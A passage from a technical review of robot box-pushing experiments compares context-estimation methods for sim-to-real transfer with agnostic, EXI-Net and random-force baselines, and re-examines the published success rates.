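| Agnostic | −287 / 93% | −359 / 69% | −381 / 68% | −541 / 32% |
| Parameter regression | −273 / 97% | −340 / 71% | −403 / 67% | −570 / 33% |
| Next-state prediction | −269 / 99% | −315 / 78% | −351 / 78% | −496 / 48% |
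| Policy loss | −277 / 97% | −322 / 78% | −475 / 59% | −592 / 31% |

Next-state prediction had the best average return in both physical tests. With the centre of mass fixed, it had the same average success rate as the policy loss, but it finished successful episodes sooner and left the box closer to the destination when it failed.

When the centre of mass was fixed, the oracle's access to the true mass and friction hardly changed the return in simulation. When the centre of mass varied, access to the true values raised the success rate from 68% to 95%, and next-state prediction recovered about a third of that gain. The direction a box turns depends on which side of its centre of mass the push passes, so the same push at the middle of a side can need opposite corrections in boxes that are loaded differently. This resembles the conflict states that Benjamins and colleagues describe.

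### Whether context helped in every setting

Policies with context did not always outperform the agnostic policy, although Iannotta and colleagues conclude that they did so across all settings. When the centre of mass varied, policies trained with parameter regression or the policy loss had lower average returns than the agnostic policy, both in simulation and on the real arm. Iannotta and colleagues acknowledge the result for parameter regression and call it the only exception. There were also exceptions on the pendulum. For example, when only the mass varied, an LSTM trained on next-state prediction scored −199, against −175 for the agnostic policy.

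On the real arm, parameter regression is better described as having no benefit than as doing harm. Its return was 29 points lower than the agnostic policy's, but individual runs typically differed from their averages by about that much, and the two policies' success rates were almost equal.

The policy-loss result is harder to interpret because one of the three training runs never learned the task, even in simulation. The published averages, spreads and best scores imply that the runs had success rates of about 88%, 85% and 4% in simulation, and about 63%, 25% and 5% on the real arm. The last figure in each list almost certainly belongs to the failed run. Without that run, the policy loss would have a success rate of about 44% on the real arm, better than the agnostic policy's 32%, and an average return of about −537, almost the same as the agnostic policy's −541.

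An engineer could have rejected the failed run before trying it on the robot. The other two runs are more troubling because they looked equally good in simulation but differed by almost 40 percentage points on the real robot. Iannotta and colleagues point out that the policy loss produced the most successful policy in both versions of the task. But they identified that policy from its results on the real arm, so an engineer choosing by simulation scores might not have picked it.

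The evidence for estimators was stronger when the centre of mass was fixed. By the same calculation, every run with next-state prediction or the policy loss had a better real return than the best agnostic run. When the centre of mass varied, next-state prediction was still better on average, but its weaker runs scored below the best agnostic run.

### Possible causes and limits

Parameter regression may have done poorly because the robot's motion does not clearly reveal the parameters, as with the two boxes that take the same force to slide. A real table also may not have a single correct friction value. Peng and colleagues note that friction can vary considerably across a surface, and that small differences in the initial contact can change how an object moves.

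The physical tests cannot confirm this explanation because the true friction was unknown, which also ruled out testing an oracle on the real arm. If a policy with parameter regression fails there, its estimates may be wrong, or it may respond badly to accurate ones. *D-REX* (2026), a method for teaching robot hands to grasp, separates these problems by first estimating an object's mass and then training a policy on that fixed estimate. In the pushing experiment, the boxes' masses were known, so comparing them with the estimated masses would check the estimate of at least one parameter.

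The simulated results also suggest that the estimators supplied more than mass and friction. With the centre of mass fixed, all three did slightly better than the oracle. The differences could be chance, but the estimators read a history, which contains useful information that the oracle lacked. Each observation includes positions but no velocities, and the duration of each action varied. An estimator that reads several steps could capture how fast the box is moving and smooth out tracking errors. Some of the estimators' benefit on the real arm may come from these effects rather than from the context.

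The comparison did not include a policy with its own memory, like the one that Peng and colleagues ran on a physical arm. Iannotta and colleagues leave this to future work, along with teacher-student training and policies that account for how uncertain an estimate is. They also note that all their results come from SAC, two tasks and at most four varying parameters, too little evidence to establish which loss suits which kind of task.

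### Supplying known and learned parameters together

Murooka, Hamaya and colleagues combined physical parameters with learned ones in *EXI-Net*, an earlier study of box-pushing. They reasoned that some properties, such as mass, friction and the position of the centre of mass, are easy to express as numbers, while others, such as an object's shape, are not. EXI-Net receives four explicit numbers for the first kind and five learned numbers for the second.

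The network is a predictive model instead of a reinforcement-learning policy. It predicts how far a push will move and turn an object:

Δs = f(a, d_explicit, d_learned)

where a specifies where and in which direction to push. Training in simulation uses the true explicit values and adjusts a separate set of learned numbers for each shape, along with the network's weights. The trained system then repeats three operations:

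1. It improves a proposed push in 100 small steps, so that the predicted result comes as close as possible to the goal.
2. The arm makes the push, and the system records how the object moved.
3. It adjusts the explicit and learned numbers in another 100 small steps, so that the model's predictions fit the pushes recorded so far.

The experiments used the same model of arm as Iannotta and colleagues did. An attempt succeeded if the object came within 2 centimetres and 5 degrees of its goal in at most 15 pushes. The physical objects were metal blocks and discs with different weights and undersides, plus four everyday objects, including a stapler and a coiled cable. The table gives average success rates (%).

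| Information given to the model | Simulation, unseen shapes | Real metal objects | Real everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | – | – |
| Recurrent memory only | 76 | 75 | 53 |
| Learned numbers only | 87 | – | – |
| Measured explicit values and learned numbers | – | 93 | – |
| Estimated explicit values and learned numbers | 100 | 99 | 98 |

In simulation, explicit and learned numbers together worked better than learned numbers alone, even though the learned-only version had nine of them. Murooka and colleagues suggest that supplying the known facts in training leaves the network less to learn.

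On the real metal objects, estimated values worked better than measured ones, even though the estimates were often far from the truth. For the square blocks, the average error was 52% of the training range, while always guessing the middle of the range would be off by at most 50% for any value inside it. The estimates worked because the system chose them to make the simulated model predict real pushes, so they could also compensate for other differences between the simulator and the real arm. Yu, Liu and Turk's search for the best context input relied on the same idea.

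This makes EXI-Net closer to next-state prediction than to parameter regression, although its explicit inputs are named after physical quantities. In both studies, fitting the observed motion worked better on a real arm than using the true parameters as training targets or measured inputs. The success rates are not comparable between the studies, because EXI-Net's arm could choose a new contact point for every push and six motion-capture cameras tracked most of its objects, whereas Iannotta and colleagues' arm had to steer the box continuously.

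EXI-Net also includes part of the memory comparison missing from Iannotta and colleagues' study. Its version with only a recurrent memory did much worse than the full system, and adding a memory to the full system made little difference. But the full system also refits its parameters after every push, and the memory-only version has no such parameters to refit. So the comparison does not show how a recurrent policy trained on reward would have performed.

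### A simpler baseline

An estimator's advantage also depends on how well the agnostic policy was trained. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared several transfer methods on a real robot arm in reaching, pushing and sliding tasks. The methods included policies with a recurrent memory and the 2017 method in which an estimator predicts the simulator's parameters.

The simplest method kept the simulator's parameters fixed and applied small random forces to the arm and the objects during training. A policy trained this way learns to recover from unexpected movements without identifying their cause. The method performed as well as the more complex ones, which included randomising the parameters and using recurrent policies. It was also easier to set up, because the engineer had to choose ranges for only 7 to 13 forces, compared with 31 to 67 simulator parameters.

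Valassakis and colleagues allowed each method at most two rounds of tuning after tests on the real arm, and more tuning might have favoured the complex methods. Their result still matters for the comparison by Iannotta and colleagues, who trained their agnostic policy with randomised parameters and tracking errors but no random forces. Adding random forces might narrow the gap between that policy and the estimators when the centre of mass is fixed, since knowing the parameters helped little there. It would probably help less with an off-centre load, where the policy needs information about which way the box will turn.
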